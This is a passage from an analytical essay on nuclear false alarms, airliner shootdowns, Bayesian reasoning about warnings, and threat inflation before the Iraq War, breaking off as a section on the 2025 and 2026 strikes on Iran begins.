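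Some false alarms are unavoidable with sensitive equipment. The satellites have to detect every launch, so they also detect other things that give off similar infrared light. Radars have the same problem. In 1960 a new American radar in Greenland picked up echoes from the moon, and the system reported a missile attack.

### The training tape and the faulty chip

On the morning of 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the Pentagon and other command posts showed a massive Soviet attack. The National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified documents, says the screens showed 1,400 missiles. Ten fighters and the president's airborne command post took off, but the president was not aboard.

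During the NORAD false alarm of November 9, 1979, screens showed more than 200 missiles on their way from submarines. Within a minute, officers noticed that the satellites were working normally and had detected no launches. The radars had detected nothing either. According to Defence Secretary Harold Brown's report to President Carter, in *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, Brzezinski and Brown, 1979), officers determined that the alarm was false in under six minutes. An Air Force history page, *November 9, 1979*, puts it at eight minutes.

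A simulated attack meant for testing had entered the live system. The cause is uncertain, although people usually blame a technician who loaded the wrong tape. Hartinger (1980), NORAD's commander, wrote that investigators could not reproduce the failure, and he left open whether a person or a computer was at fault.

The second alarm came at about 2:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, at the headquarters of Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled America's bombers and land-based missiles. A screen showed two submarine-launched missiles, then 200. SAC ordered its bomber crews to start their engines. The screen cleared, then showed 2,020 land-based missiles. Twelve minutes after the first warning, a Pentagon screen showed 200 submarine-launched missiles, and soon afterwards 220 land-based missiles that had supposedly already landed.

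Officers could tell the warning was false because the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers did not follow any pattern a real attack would produce, and different command posts were seeing different numbers. They doubted it within minutes but took 32 minutes to close the incident, and by then the Pacific Command's airborne command post had taken off.

A faulty computer chip worth 46 cents caused the false alarm. To test its lines, NORAD constantly sent the other command posts messages in the format of an attack report, with zeros for the number of missiles. The chip changed some of the zeros to twos. NORAD's own screens got their data by another route, so its officers could not see what the other posts were seeing. Three days later, while engineers were running the same equipment to find the fault, the false alarm recurred and SAC's crews started their engines again.

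One of these alarms nearly reached the president. In a memoir quoted in the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), the former CIA director Robert Gates describes calls that woke Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, at three in the morning. The first call reported about 250 missiles and the second 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute away from calling Carter when he learned in a third call that other warning systems had detected no launches. Gates links the calls to the alarm caused by the training tape, but that alarm came in the daytime, so the hour fits June 1980 better.

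### Five missiles and a research rocket

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system reported a missile launch from a base in Montana, and then four more. Russia Matters' *Nuclear Near Miss* (2018) recounts that the duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, had ten minutes to judge whether the attack was real. He decided that the alarm was false because his superiors had often told him that an American attack would be massive, and five missiles were too few for that.

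This reasoning was sound, because a fault is much more likely than a real first strike to show exactly five missiles. Petrov also noted that ground radars had detected nothing. That was weaker evidence in the first few minutes, because the radars could not detect a missile until it rose above the horizon. Investigators later found that a satellite had registered sunlight reflected from cloud tops as rocket flames.

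On 25 January 1995, the first warning came from Russian radar, which had detected a large rocket launched by Norwegian and American scientists to study the northern lights. According to Forden's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*, the radar crews thought it looked like a Trident missile fired from an American submarine to blind their radars with a high-altitude nuclear explosion before a larger attack. Norway had told Russia about the launch, but according to the Jamestown Foundation the notice got lost in the Russian bureaucracy.

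President Boris Yeltsin for the first time activated his "nuclear briefcase", which connected him to his military advisers. By some accounts, repeated by the engineering website GlobalSpec, he had less than five minutes to decide. Radar crews then reported that the rocket was heading out to sea. Forden, a weapons analyst, infers that Russia's satellites also showed Yeltsin that no missiles had been launched from the American missile fields. When Norway launched another research rocket in 1999, the Russians detected it and correctly judged it harmless.

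### Two airliners

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when an aircraft took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that both airliners and fighters used. The crew took it for an F-14 fighter diving towards the ship and shot it down. It was Iran Air Flight 655, on a scheduled trip to Dubai, and all 290 people aboard died. The American military investigation found that the ship's equipment had correctly recorded the aircraft as climbing and sending a civilian identification code. The captain had less than four minutes between learning of the aircraft and deciding to fire. He also knew the danger of missing a real attack, because the year before, Iraqi missiles had killed 37 sailors on another American ship in the Gulf, the USS *Stark*, which had not fired back.

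On 8 January 2020 Iran fired missiles at American troops in Iraq and expected retaliation. A few hours later an Iranian air-defence crew near Tehran shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 shortly after take-off, killing all 176 people aboard. Iran's official investigation blamed the crew's failure to realign its launcher properly after moving it, which made the airliner appear to be coming from another direction. The operator could not reach his superiors and fired without the required permission. An Iranian commander said the operator had ten seconds to decide. Canada and Ukraine, which lost many citizens, criticised the report as incomplete.

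In both cases the information that would have exposed the error was readily available, but the people who judged the alarm could also fire the weapon. The American officers who watched for missiles could send crews to their bombers and have command aircraft take off, both of which they could reverse, but they could not launch a nuclear missile. Hart and Goldwater recommended separating the job of deciding whether an attack was under way from the job of responding to it.

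Waiting was also more dangerous for the *Vincennes* than for a bomber crew sitting with its engines running, which could safely wait another ten minutes. If the aircraft had been an attacking fighter, the ship would have had no second chance to defend itself.

### How likely is an alarm to be real?

Suppose a warning system detects every real attack and raises one false alarm a year, and the chance of a real attack is 1 in 1,000 each year. Over 1,000 years, the system would raise about 1,000 false alarms and one real alarm. Any given alarm would have about a 0.1% chance of being real.

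The table shows the effect of adding a second, independent sensor that detects 99% of attacks and wrongly confirms 1% of false alarms, and then a third sensor of the same quality. The results follow from Bayes' rule.

| What the sensors report | Real attacks in 1,000 years | False alarms in 1,000 years | Chance that the attack is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| First sensor only | 1 | 1,000 | 0.1% |
| First and second agree | 0.99 | 10 | 9% |
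| All three agree | 0.98 | 0.1 | 91% |
| First reports an attack, second does not | 0.01 | 990 | 0.001% |

The bottom row helps explain why the two American alarms did not escalate. Once officers knew that a working sensor had detected nothing, the chance of a real attack was tiny.

A confirmed alarm with a 9% chance of being real might justify an air strike under the threshold formula, but a nuclear launch would require a much higher chance because it does not stop missiles already in flight. William Odom, a White House military aide, argued in a 1979 memorandum published by the National Security Archive (2019) that a quick launch would only hit empty Soviet silos. Suppose a launch would prevent a tenth of the harm from a real attack, but would start a nuclear war nine times out of ten if no attack was coming. The threshold is then 90%, even if the launch does no other harm. Confirmation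 by two sensors leaves the probability of a real attack far below that threshold, and a third sensor barely raises it to 90%.

All these results depend on the base rate of 1 in 1,000, which nobody can measure. In *Minimization of Attack Risk with Bayesian Detection Criteria*, Standley, Nuño and Sharpe use a similar test, in which a government acts only if the evidence has a high enough likelihood ratio, given the base rate and how harmful each kind of mistake would be. From the record of wars between 1816 and 2007, they estimate that NATO has about an 8.8% chance of being attacked each year. At that rate, a single alarm would have about an 8% chance of being real and a confirmed one about 90%. But their estimate is based on all kinds of wars between states, few of which resembled a surprise nuclear attack.

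The base rate also changes from week to week. In a crisis week with a 1% chance of attack, if false alarms still came once a year on average, an unconfirmed alarm would have about a 34% chance of being real, and a confirmed one about 98%. So officers are right to take an alarm more seriously in a crisis.

The crews that shot down the two airliners did this too, and had good reason to expect an attack. But each crew was near an airport from which harmless aircraft took off every day, so it could have false alarms far more often than once a year. Raising the estimated chance of an attack without also counting the airliners gives much too high a probability that an alarm is real.

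### When sensors share a fault

The chance rises from 0.1% to 9% only if the second sensor's errors are independent of the first's. Suppose that one in ten of the first sensor's 1,000 false alarms comes from a fault that also affects the second. The second sensor would wrongly confirm all 100 of those, and about 9 of the other 900 by chance. That makes about 109 confirmed false alarms for every confirmed attack, so the chance that a confirmed alarm is real falls to 0.9%. Adding a third sensor with the same weakness would raise it only to about 1%, compared with 91% if all three sensors' errors were independent.

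In 1979, command posts in Colorado, Nebraska, Maryland and the Pentagon all appeared to confirm an attack, but their screens were repeating data from one computer, so together they were no better evidence than a single screen. Checking the satellites and radars directly helped.

The United States requires two kinds of sensor that work on different physical principles to confirm an attack, a rule known as "dual phenomenology". Satellites detect the heat of a rocket motor, and radars detect a solid object in flight. Sunlight on clouds can resemble a rocket motor in satellite data, but it doesn't produce the radar track of a missile. Wright and Fetter write that under current doctrine the United States may launch its silo-based missiles on warning only if both satellites and radars have detected the attack.

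The rule reduces the time left to respond. Radars detect an ordinary long-range missile about 10 minutes after launch, which leaves 20 minutes before it lands. A fractional orbital bombardment system puts a warhead into low orbit and brings it down before it completes a full orbit. Radars might not detect it until the 15th minute, with five minutes left, and could not show where it would land until about two minutes before it hit.

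A government that feared such an attack might act on its satellites alone, which in the example would mean acting on a 0.1% chance of a real attack instead of a 9% chance. Wright and Fetter think shorter decision times would be destabilising. They suggest preparing responses in advance and, in a crisis, moving the president or possible successors to places that could survive an attack. If the government can still respond after the warheads land, it loses much less by waiting for the radars.

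### Warnings that people ignore

If only one alarm in a thousand were real, an officer who dismissed them all would be right 999 times but miss the only attack. After the false alarms of June 1980, Defense Secretary Harold Brown told President Carter that he was determined not to let repeated false alarms cause people to ignore a real one (Department of Defense, *False Missile Alert*, 1980). Marshall Shulman, a senior State Department adviser, had already complained of "complacency" about handling false alarms.

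In the spring of 1973, Israel mobilised part of its army against an Egyptian attack that did not come, although the head of military intelligence had said that war was unlikely. Because he had been right, he was easier to believe when he said so again in October. Egypt and Syria attacked on 6 October, before Israel had finished calling up its reserves.

An enemy could also produce false alarms on purpose. Hart and Goldwater praised the controllers for recognising bad data in June 1980, but asked whether they could have dealt with a real attack that began with bad data.

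Telling officers to be more sceptical would reduce false alarms but increase the risk of missing an attack. Removing a source of false alarms doesn't add that risk. After the false alarms of June 1980, NORAD changed its test messages so that they no longer looked like attack reports, and it installed a display of what it was sending to the other posts. SAC's duty officer had orders to alert the bomber crews at any sign of an attack. Under new orders, he would usually compare NORAD's data with the sensors' first. This could delay the crews slightly if an attack was real, but it made another needless alert much less likely.

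### Safety or luck?

Brown concluded from the 1979 alarm that the system corrected its errors before they could spread dangerously. Hart and Goldwater wrote that the alarms of June 1980 had in no way brought the United States close to nuclear war. But GAO, the auditing agency of Congress, testified in 1985 that the false warnings had brought American forces "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". The two views may differ mainly over what counts as close. A bomber with its engines running is many steps from an attack, but the other side might not see it that way. After the 1979 alarm the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, wrote to Carter that such errors were extremely dangerous. When reporters asked whether an American alert could set off a Soviet one, a Pentagon official would not rule it out.

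The political scientist Scott Sagan argues that commanders might have reacted more strongly to the same faults if relations with Moscow had been worse, or if the Soviet Union had been testing missiles during the alarm. Soviet training launches on 15 March 1980 had led to a threat assessment conference only eleven weeks before the chip failed. If the launches had coincided with the chip failure, satellites would have detected real missiles while the screens showed false ones. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* argues that such errors are common enough that some combination of them will eventually look convincing.

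Surviving four false alarms is only weak evidence of safety, as was the peaceful end of the Cold War. Even if each alarm had carried a 10% chance of a mistaken launch, the chance of getting through all four without one would have been 66%.

The number of checks left when somebody stopped each false alarm is more useful to know than the number of alarms. Several checks were left in 1979 and 1980. Data from working satellites and radars contradicted the screens almost from the start, and nobody had yet called the president.

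The Soviet alarm of 1983 left a smaller margin of safety, because the sensor at fault was the one meant to detect launches first. Forden thinks the Soviet Union might have launched its missiles by mistake if the sunlight had looked like hundreds of rockets. That probably overstates the danger, because the alarm went automatically to the General Staff, which could wait for the radars, and Soviet forces planned mainly to retaliate after warheads had exploded on their territory. According to RFE/RL, Russia's UN mission said in 2006 that neither Russia nor the United States could even consider using nuclear weapons on data from a single source. The mission had an interest in saying so, but its claim fits what is known of Soviet plans.

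Russia Matters' *This Week in History* (2020) quotes a former CIA official who called the Norwegian rocket incident the most dangerous moment of the nuclear missile age, but questions that claim. The Cold War was over, so a surprise attack was already unlikely, and there was only one rocket, which was flying away from Russia.

Officials have been too confident about their repairs. In November 1979, Brown told Carter that a ban on connecting the test computer without warning had made another such incident impossible. Test data did not cause another false alarm, but a failed computer chip did seven months later. The military also spent $16 million on a separate test centre, but GAO found in 1985 that false events had not stopped. Repairs prevent faults that engineers have already found, while checking a second kind of sensor can also expose faults that nobody has thought of, if officers have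 time to do it.

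## Why are threats exaggerated, and how far should an interested warning be discounted?

The false alarms at NORAD came from equipment, but warnings about weapons programmes come from people, some of whom want the government to act.

In *American Foreign Policy and The Politics of Fear*, Thrall and Cramer define threat inflation as an effort by elites to create more concern about a threat than a disinterested analysis would justify. Such inflation is hard to prove. A warning that turns out wrong need not have been inflated, since an honest analyst who gives each of ten threats a 30% chance of being real should expect about seven of them to be unreal. To prove inflation, a critic has to know what a disinterested analyst would have concluded from the same evidence at the time. Much of that evidence is usually secret, and most of the people who have seen it work for the government that gave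 the warning.

Kaufmann (2004), in *Threat Inflation and the Failure of the Marketplace of Ideas*, suggests four signs to look for:

- claims that go beyond what disinterested experts would find plausible
- worst-case claims on many questions that have little to do with one another
- double standards that favour alarming evidence over reassuring evidence
- circular reasoning, as when American officials cited Saddam Hussein's hostile intentions as evidence of weapons, and the weapons as evidence of his intentions

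Outsiders can look for the second sign without seeing the secret file. If five unrelated estimates were each as likely to be too high as too low, all five would be too high only about 3% of the time. But a shared assumption, such as that Iraq was hiding everything, could make all five too high without anyone intending to deceive. The signs can therefore reveal bias, but not whether it was deliberate.

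### Who gains from a warning?

Leaders who already want a war have the clearest motive to exaggerate a threat. Kaufmann writes that President Bush and his senior officials had been determined since early 2001 to remove Saddam Hussein, but began their public campaign only in the summer of 2002. Paul Wolfowitz, the deputy defence secretary, later said they had settled on weapons of mass destruction because it was the one issue everyone could agree on. People with several reasons for a policy usually stress the most persuasive one, so his remark doesn't show that he disbelieved in the weapons.

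The Cato Institute's *Alarums and Excursions* offers a more general explanation, which is that the United States is powerful enough to adopt ambitious goals abroad, and its leaders exaggerate threats to win support for them. The habit is not limited to people who want wars. *The Promise and Peril of Threat Politics* (Rosenberg, 2025) describes a long tradition in both American parties of using fear to persuade, with China and climate change as examples.

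Some industries and agencies also benefit from fear. In a 2011 review, Kreps summarises Christopher Preble's argument that defence firms have placed facilities in every congressional district, so members of Congress protect weapons programmes to save local jobs. The New Republic's *Overblown* reviews a book by the political scientist John Mueller, who blames a "terrorism industry" for making Americans so fearful. These arguments identify who benefits from exaggeration, which is weaker evidence than direct proof that someone exaggerated.

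Exiles and allies may want a stronger country to fight their enemy for them. In early 2002 the Iraqi National Congress, an exile group that the U.S. Congress had voted to fund, introduced American intelligence to a man who described mobile biological laboratories. Within months the Defense Intelligence Agency warned other agencies that he was a fabricator, but it never recalled his report, and analysts were using it again by July. Kaufmann also mentions a leaked CIA assessment that Kuwait might have invented an Iraqi plot to kill former President George H. W. Bush in 1993, to impress on the Americans that Iraq was still a threat. Similar motives may shape allied warnings about Iran.

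Analysts have a milder motive to exaggerate, because they expect more blame for a missed attack than for a false alarm. Leaders have an advantage in public debate because they decide which secrets to release. They can publish the alarming reports and tell critics that they would change their minds if they saw the rest.

Much of the research on threat inflation concerns Iraq. Kreps warns that generalising from that case could lead scholars to expect exaggeration too often.

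### What the agencies judged about Iraq

In September 2002, when Congress was already debating military action against Iraq, members of the Senate Intelligence Committee asked for a National Intelligence Estimate, a formal joint judgment by the American intelligence agencies. According to *The Rapid Production of the October 2002 National Intelligence Estimate*, part of a later Senate inquiry, the agencies had never produced one devoted to Iraq's weapons of mass destruction.

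In *Iraq's Continuing Programs for Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2002), US intelligence agencies judged with high confidence that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons. They thought it probably had at least 100 tons of chemical agents and possibly 500, but admitted they had little specific information about the stockpile. They judged with moderate confidence that Iraq had no nuclear weapon but was likely to have one by 2007 to 2009.

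The State Department's intelligence bureau dissented on the nuclear programme. It accepted that Saddam wanted nuclear weapons and was making at least a limited effort to get them, but saw no compelling evidence of a comprehensive programme and declined to predict when he would get them. Much depended on the purpose of the aluminium tubes Iraq was trying to buy. Most agencies thought they were for centrifuges, which enrich uranium. The bureau thought they were probably for artillery rockets, because Iraq wanted so many, had tested them in a way that did not suit centrifuges and had taken little trouble to hide the purchases.

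Experts at the Energy Department also correctly doubted that the tubes were for centrifuges, although their department agreed on other grounds that Iraq had restarted its nuclear programme. Air Force intelligence correctly rejected the view that Iraq was developing drones mainly to spread chemical or biological agents, because the small size of its new drone made reconnaissance seem a more likely purpose.

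The agencies were much less sure when Saddam would use his weapons or whether he would share them with al-Qaeda, and they had low confidence in both judgments. They thought he was avoiding terrorist attacks on the United States for the time being, because exposure would give Washington a stronger reason for war. But they judged that he would probably attempt attacks on American soil if he feared an imminent attack that threatened his regime.

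This last judgment was an argument against invading, because it implies a high value of *b* in the threshold formula, where *b* is the chance that a strike provokes an attack. If *b* was 60%, the threshold would have been at least 37.5%, even if the war had no other downside and was certain to stop any attack Saddam was already planning. A hurried attack by Iraqi agents might have been small or might have failed, which would lower the threshold. But the agencies gave no reason to think that the chance of an unprovoked attack was close to a third.

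### What officials told the public

The government published a shorter version of the estimate that October, *Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction Programs* (2002). The agencies had written "We judge that Iraq has continued" its weapons programmes. The public version omits "We judge that", as well as the note directing readers to the State Department's dissent. The White House released parts of the classified text in July 2003, and an Australian Parliament appendix marks the words the public had not seen.

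The public version also claimed that all intelligence experts agreed Iraq was seeking nuclear weapons. The claim was defensible if "seeking" meant wanting them and making some effort, but it hid the disagreement over whether Iraq had a serious programme to build them.

Officials went further in speeches and interviews. Cheney said in the late summer of 2002 that Iraq had restarted its nuclear programme and would probably have weapons "fairly soon". In September, Defence Secretary Donald Rumsfeld claimed to have "bulletproof" evidence of a link between Saddam and al-Qaeda. Cheney said it was credible that Mohamed Atta, who led the September 11 hijackers, had met an Iraqi intelligence officer in Prague. According to Kaufmann, the FBI and CIA had already concluded that no such meeting took place.

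The claim that Saddam could not be deterred was at least as important, because without it his weapons would have been much less frightening. In 2000, before she became national security adviser, Rice wrote that any attempt by Iraq to use such weapons would bring "national obliteration". The Carnegie Endowment (2004) describes how officials later treated Saddam's cruelty as proof that threats would not restrain him. Opponents of the war then had to start by conceding that he was cruel, which was true but did not show whether he could be deterred.

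Kenneth Pollack, whose book won over many moderates and liberals, offered better evidence by listing seven reckless decisions Saddam had made. Kaufmann disputes all seven. In January 1991, for example, the United States sent a letter threatening severe retaliation if Iraq used chemical weapons. Iraq didn't use them, but Pollack noted that the letter also mentioned Kuwait's oil wells, which Iraq set on fire. Kaufmann answers that James Baker, the secretary of state who delivered the threat, described it as applying only to chemical attacks. If so, Saddam avoided exactly what the Americans had threatened to punish. This is good evidence that he could be deterred while he expected to stay in power, but it is less reassuring about what he would do if invaded.

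The most famous public claim was Bush's statement in January 2003 that Britain had learned of Iraqi attempts to buy uranium in Africa. Kaufmann writes that the CIA had already told the White House that documents about a purchase from Niger were forgeries. The WMD Commission, which had access to the agencies' records, found instead that the CIA had held the documents since October without checking them, and that nobody in the agencies asked Bush to remove the line. The Commission's account is more reliable on this point and puts more of the blame on the agencies. But the White House had some warning, because the State Department's bureau had called the African reports "highly dubious" in the October estimate.

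International inspectors recognised the forgeries immediately. One document mentioned a meeting on "Wednesday, July 7, 2000", which was a Friday.

### What investigators found

After the invasion, the Iraq Survey Group searched the country for the weapons and interviewed the people who would have made them. The table compares its findings, as the WMD Commission reports them, with what the agencies and officials had claimed. The last row uses Kaufmann's account of the public statements.

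| Subject | Agencies in October 2002 | Officials in public | After the invasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Likely by 2007 to 2009, with the State Department dissenting | Cheney: "fairly soon" | Iraq had not tried to rebuild its programme after 1991 |
| Biological weapons | Iraq had them, and mobile plants to make more | Cheney: Iraq had increased its capacity to make and deliver them | Iraq had destroyed its stocks in 1991 and 1992, and had no mobile plants |
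| Chemical weapons | Probably 100 to 500 tons | Rumsfeld: "we know where they are" | No substantial stocks |
| Links with terrorists | Low confidence about whether Iraq would share weapons with al-Qaeda | Cheney: a meeting with Atta was credible | Bush: no evidence that Saddam was involved in September 11 |

Officials and intelligence agencies both exaggerated the threat from Iraq, but on different subjects. On chemical and biological weapons, officials mostly added certainty to claims that the agencies had already got wrong. On links with terrorists, and on how soon Iraq would have a nuclear weapon, officials went well beyond what the agencies had said. Kaufmann argues that the administration's errors did not come from the agencies' mistakes. This is persuasive for the terrorist links but hard to accept for biological weapons, because the agencies were highly confident that Iraq had them.

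The Commission found no evidence that political pressure had changed the analysts' judgments. The analysts all denied it, though they had an obvious reason to, and people can respond to pressure without noticing. But the Commission also found a simpler explanation for their judgments in how they handled evidence. It was reasonable to suspect Iraq of hiding weapons, because it had used chemical weapons, deceived inspectors and failed to account for old stocks. Over time, analysts came to take the suspicion for granted and to require proof that Iraq did *not* have weapons.

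When Iraq said the aluminium tubes were for rockets, analysts called this a cover story. The CIA told a senior policymaker that the failure to find the mobile laboratories after years of searching showed how well hidden they were.

This reasoning breaks Bayes' rule. If finding a laboratory would raise the probability that laboratories exist, failing to find one must lower it, at least a little. If a search had a 30% chance of finding any laboratories that existed, one failed search should lower a 50% estimate to about 41%. An analyst who thinks Iraq is very good at hiding things should lower the estimate by less, but never raise it.

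### Why public debate didn't correct the errors

Many of the public claims were open to challenge before the war, and some experts and journalists did challenge them. Kaufmann asks why this had so little effect in a democracy, where open debate should expose bad arguments for war. He gives five reasons:

- Officials changed the question from whether Iraq could be contained to whether Saddam could be deterred from attacking Americans.
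- The White House controlled which intelligence the public saw.
- People gave the president more credence than outside critics.
- The press, independent experts and opposition politicians failed to act as a check.
- The September 11 attacks had created an atmosphere of crisis.

The first reason comes from voting theory. A group that keeps losing on one issue can sometimes win by making another issue more important. Most Americans who thought about Iraq as a danger to its neighbours had been satisfied with containment. If they became convinced that Saddam wanted to attack the United States, they could support an invasion without changing their minds about how to deal with the danger to Iraq's neighbours.

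Since all but the last reason are built into American politics, Kaufmann thinks similar failures could happen again. Ronald Krebs disagreed with him in their exchange, *Selling the Market Short?* (Krebs and Kaufmann 2005), arguing that September 11 mattered far more than the powers of the presidency. As Duck of Minerva's *Was effective opposition to the Iraq War impossible?* (2005) quotes him, the attacks made Americans think about what was possible instead of what was probable, much as Cheney's one percent doctrine did. Opponents of the war could say that Saddam probably wouldn't attack, but this no longer won arguments. Many Democrats kept quiet because they had nothing persuasive to say, not because they believed Bush.

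Polls in Kaufmann's 2004 article provide some support for the competing explanation he defended in the exchange. Support for invading Iraq reached 74% in November 2001, fell to about 50% by August 2002, and rose to 66% by March 2003. Fear after September 11 can explain the first peak, but the later rise began nearly a year after the attacks, when officials started their campaign. But about half the public supported an invasion before that campaign, so it cannot have created all the support. Fear probably made the public receptive, and officials then took advantage of that fear.

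Daniel Nexon, who wrote the Duck of Minerva post, found Krebs largely convincing but saw a risk of circular reasoning, because the opposition's failure doesn't prove that it had to fail. Better organised opponents, or less technical arguments, might have done more. According to Kreps, Jane Cramer thinks Democrats in Congress voted for the war because patriots in American politics are expected to look strong on defence. Cramer's *Militarized Patriotism* (2007) rejected both presidential power and public fear as the main explanation.

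Scholars disagree about whether the Bush administration believed its own warnings about Iraq. *Why Did the United States Invade Iraq?* (Stieb 2023) divides them into two schools. The security school, which includes Melvyn Leffler and Robert Jervis, holds that Bush and his advisers sincerely feared another attack and saw Iraq as the most likely source. Even analysts in countries that opposed the war mostly thought Iraq had banned weapons. The hegemony school, which includes Ahsan Butt, holds that leaders used the threat as a pretext to extend American power. Its members distrust the security school's reliance on what officials said about their own motives, because officials have good reason to deny less respectable ones.

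Stieb notes that scholars have seen only a fraction of the documents, so the dispute may last. But someone can believe a threat is real and still exaggerate the evidence for it. Officials may well have believed in the chemical weapons while knowing that the evidence for a meeting in Prague was poor.

### How much to discount

A minister who receives a warning needs to know the likelihood ratio of the source's warnings, which is how much more likely the source is to warn when a threat is real than when it is not. The minister can judge the warning without knowing whether the source is sincere.

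Suppose that 100 of 1,000 suspected threats are real. If an ally warns about all 100 and also about 720 (80%) of the 900 false ones, only 100 of its 820 warnings are correct, so a warning raises the probability that a threat is real from 10% to 12%. If the ally instead warns about only 90 (10%) of the false ones, 100 of its 190 warnings are correct, and a warning raises the probability to 53%.

| Share of unreal threats the source warns about | Likelihood ratio of a warning | Probability after a warning, starting from 10% |
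|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 10% |
| 80% | 1.25 | 12% |
| 50% | 2 | 18% |
| 10% | 10 | 53% |
| 1% | 100 | 92% |

This calculation does not include motive, but motive helps in judging a source without a long record, because a source that gains from a strike is more likely to warn about unreal threats. If the minister thinks the ally's rate of false warnings is equally likely to be 80% or 10%, the average is 45%. A warning should raise the probability to about 20%, well below the midpoint between 12% and 53%. The discount is steep because a careless ally gives more false warnings, so an unexplained warning makes it more likely that the ally is careless.

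The silence of an alarmist source can be more informative than its warnings. If an ally warns about every real threat and most unreal ones, its silence is strongly reassuring. Bush's officials never said that Iraq was actively trying to buy weapons-grade uranium, a claim that would have been far more alarming than the Niger story. Kaufmann infers that they had no intelligence of such attempts, even of poor quality.

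An interested source may also pass on documents or photographs, which an analyst can assess separately, but the source chooses which ones to pass on. Suppose an ally has ten independent reports, each with a 60% chance of looking alarming if the threat is real and a 20% chance if it is not. If the analyst picks one report at random and it looks alarming, the probability that the threat is real rises from 10% to 25%. But if the ally looks through all ten and hands over an alarming one, the probability rises only to about 11%, because the ally had an 89% chance of finding at least one such report even with no threat. An analyst should therefore ask to see the reports the ally left out.

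### A hundred reports from one man

In the 1990s the agencies judged only that Iraq could have biological weapons. By October 2002 they judged with high confidence that it had them, mainly because an Iraqi chemical engineer codenamed "Curveball" claimed to have seen mobile plants for making them.

Curveball was talking to a foreign intelligence service, which refused to let the Americans question him. It passed its notes to the Defense Intelligence Agency, which distributed almost 100 reports between January 2000 and September 2001 without trying to find out whether he was truthful. The agency thought checking this was the analysts' job. The analysts judged his story technically plausible and called him "credible", which other readers took to mean he was reliable.

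Analysts who count every report as new evidence can become nearly certain from many very weak reports. Suppose each report is only 10% more likely if the plants exist than if they don't. A hundred such reports, each multiplying the odds by 1.1, would raise a 10% probability to over 99.9%. But Curveball had to invent the plants only once. After that, a liar and an honest witness would both keep supplying details, so further reports would add almost nothing unless somebody could check them. The probability should have stayed near 11%.

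Some details of his account could be checked, and the evidence counted against him. In 2001, two foreign intelligence services noted that photographs showed a wall across a path he said the trailers used. Analysts dismissed this evidence and speculated that Iraq had built a temporary wall to deceive them.

There were other reasons to doubt Curveball. The one American official who met him, in May 2000, found him badly hungover and fluent in English, which his handlers had said he didn't speak. In 2002 another foreign intelligence service thought parts of his behaviour were typical of fabricators. A CIA manager later noticed that he had become less helpful once he no longer needed help with resettlement. In autumn 2002, according to a CIA division chief, a representative of the service handling Curveball said that Curveball had had a nervous breakdown and might be making things up. The division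 chief thought this was "no big deal", because he assumed the agencies had plenty of other sources.

Besides Curveball, the agencies had three sources, each of whom had provided one report about mobile plants. One was the man from the Iraqi National Congress, already exposed as a fabricator, and another would later take back his story, in October 2003. The agencies nevertheless attributed the finding to "multiple sensitive sources". Secretary of State Colin Powell used the same sources when he addressed the UN Security Council in February 2003. He was trying to remove doubtful material from his speech, but nobody told him about the problems with Curveball.

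After the invasion, coalition forces found two suspicious trailers, and Curveball seemed to confirm his own story by identifying parts that he said resembled those in the mobile plants. The Iraq Survey Group later concluded that the trailers were for making hydrogen. The CIA withdrew Curveball's reports in May 2004.

Agreement between governments can hide the same problem. At least one other foreign service was also receiving Curveball's reports, so its belief in mobile plants was not independent support for the American view. Before counting two agencies' warnings as separate evidence, an analyst has to trace each one to its original source.

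### When distrust causes missed attacks

Other warnings about Iraq deserved more attention. Before the 1991 Gulf War, American intelligence agencies thought Iraq might have made up to 1,000 litres of biological agents. In 1995, after inspectors confronted it with evidence of suspicious imports and Saddam's son-in-law defected, Iraq admitted to making about 30,000 litres and filling 157 bombs and 25 missile warheads. The WMD Commission notes that some informants had by then reported that the earlier estimates were much too low.

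Defectors had also helped reveal the breadth of Iraq's nuclear programme after the war. Kaufmann disputes that the agencies had greatly underestimated it, because they thought Iraq would not have a weapon until the late 1990s and he calculates that it might have produced one by 1996. Iraq had finished only eight of 90 planned electromagnetic separators at its first large plant, and one of 120 centrifuges for a trial system. He is probably right that the agencies' date was not far off, but they still missed much of the programme. His argument does not apply to biological weapons, where the error was about thirtyfold.

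A minister who stopped listening to defectors because of Curveball would also miss what truthful defectors had to say. Ignoring a warning leaves the minister with the base rate, not a probability of zero. If an alarmist ally warns about all real threats and 80% of unreal ones, its warning is still slight evidence that the threat is real. Such a warning would raise a probability of 10% to about 12%, which could matter if the threshold for striking is 10%, but nobody knows an ally's habits well enough to rely on so small a difference.

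It makes more sense to use such a warning as a reason to check. Suppose the minister sends inspectors who detect 90% of real threats and wrongly flag 10% of unreal ones. A positive result would raise the probability from 12% to about 56%, and a negative one would reduce it to about 1.5%. The inspectors' result matters far more than the ally's warning, provided they don't rely on the ally for their evidence.

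Agencies can also remove bad evidence without becoming more suspicious of every source. The Commission thought a uniform rule requiring agencies to recall or reissue reports from known fabricators could have kept the exile group's source out of the October estimate. Recalling those reports would not have made the agencies more likely to miss a real weapons programme.

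## What evidence did the 2025 and 2026 strikes on Iran rest on?

Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites between 13 and 24 June 2025, and the United States bombed three of them on 22 June. On 28 February 2026, Israel and the United States began a longer war against Iran, and their opening strikes killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Both times, Israeli and American leaders said they were stopping Iran from getting a nuclear weapon.

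The danger depended on how much enriched uranium Iran held, how long it would need to build a weapon, whether its leaders had decided to build one, and whether they meant to attack. Nuclear bombs usually use uranium enriched to about 90%, and Iran had enriched some of its stock to 60%. The table compares the main evidence before each war.

| | Before June 2025 | Before February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
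| Uranium at 60% | About 441 kg, nearly all of it checked by inspectors | Probably much the same, but unchecked since June 2025 |
| Time needed | Two weeks or less to enrich enough for one bomb, then months or more than a year to build it | Less clear, because the known enrichment plants were wrecked |
| Decision to build | Probably not taken | Iran was not actively building a weapon |
| Intention to attack | Long-standing hostility to Israel and the United States | The same hostility, but no sign of a planned first strike on the United States |

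### June 2025
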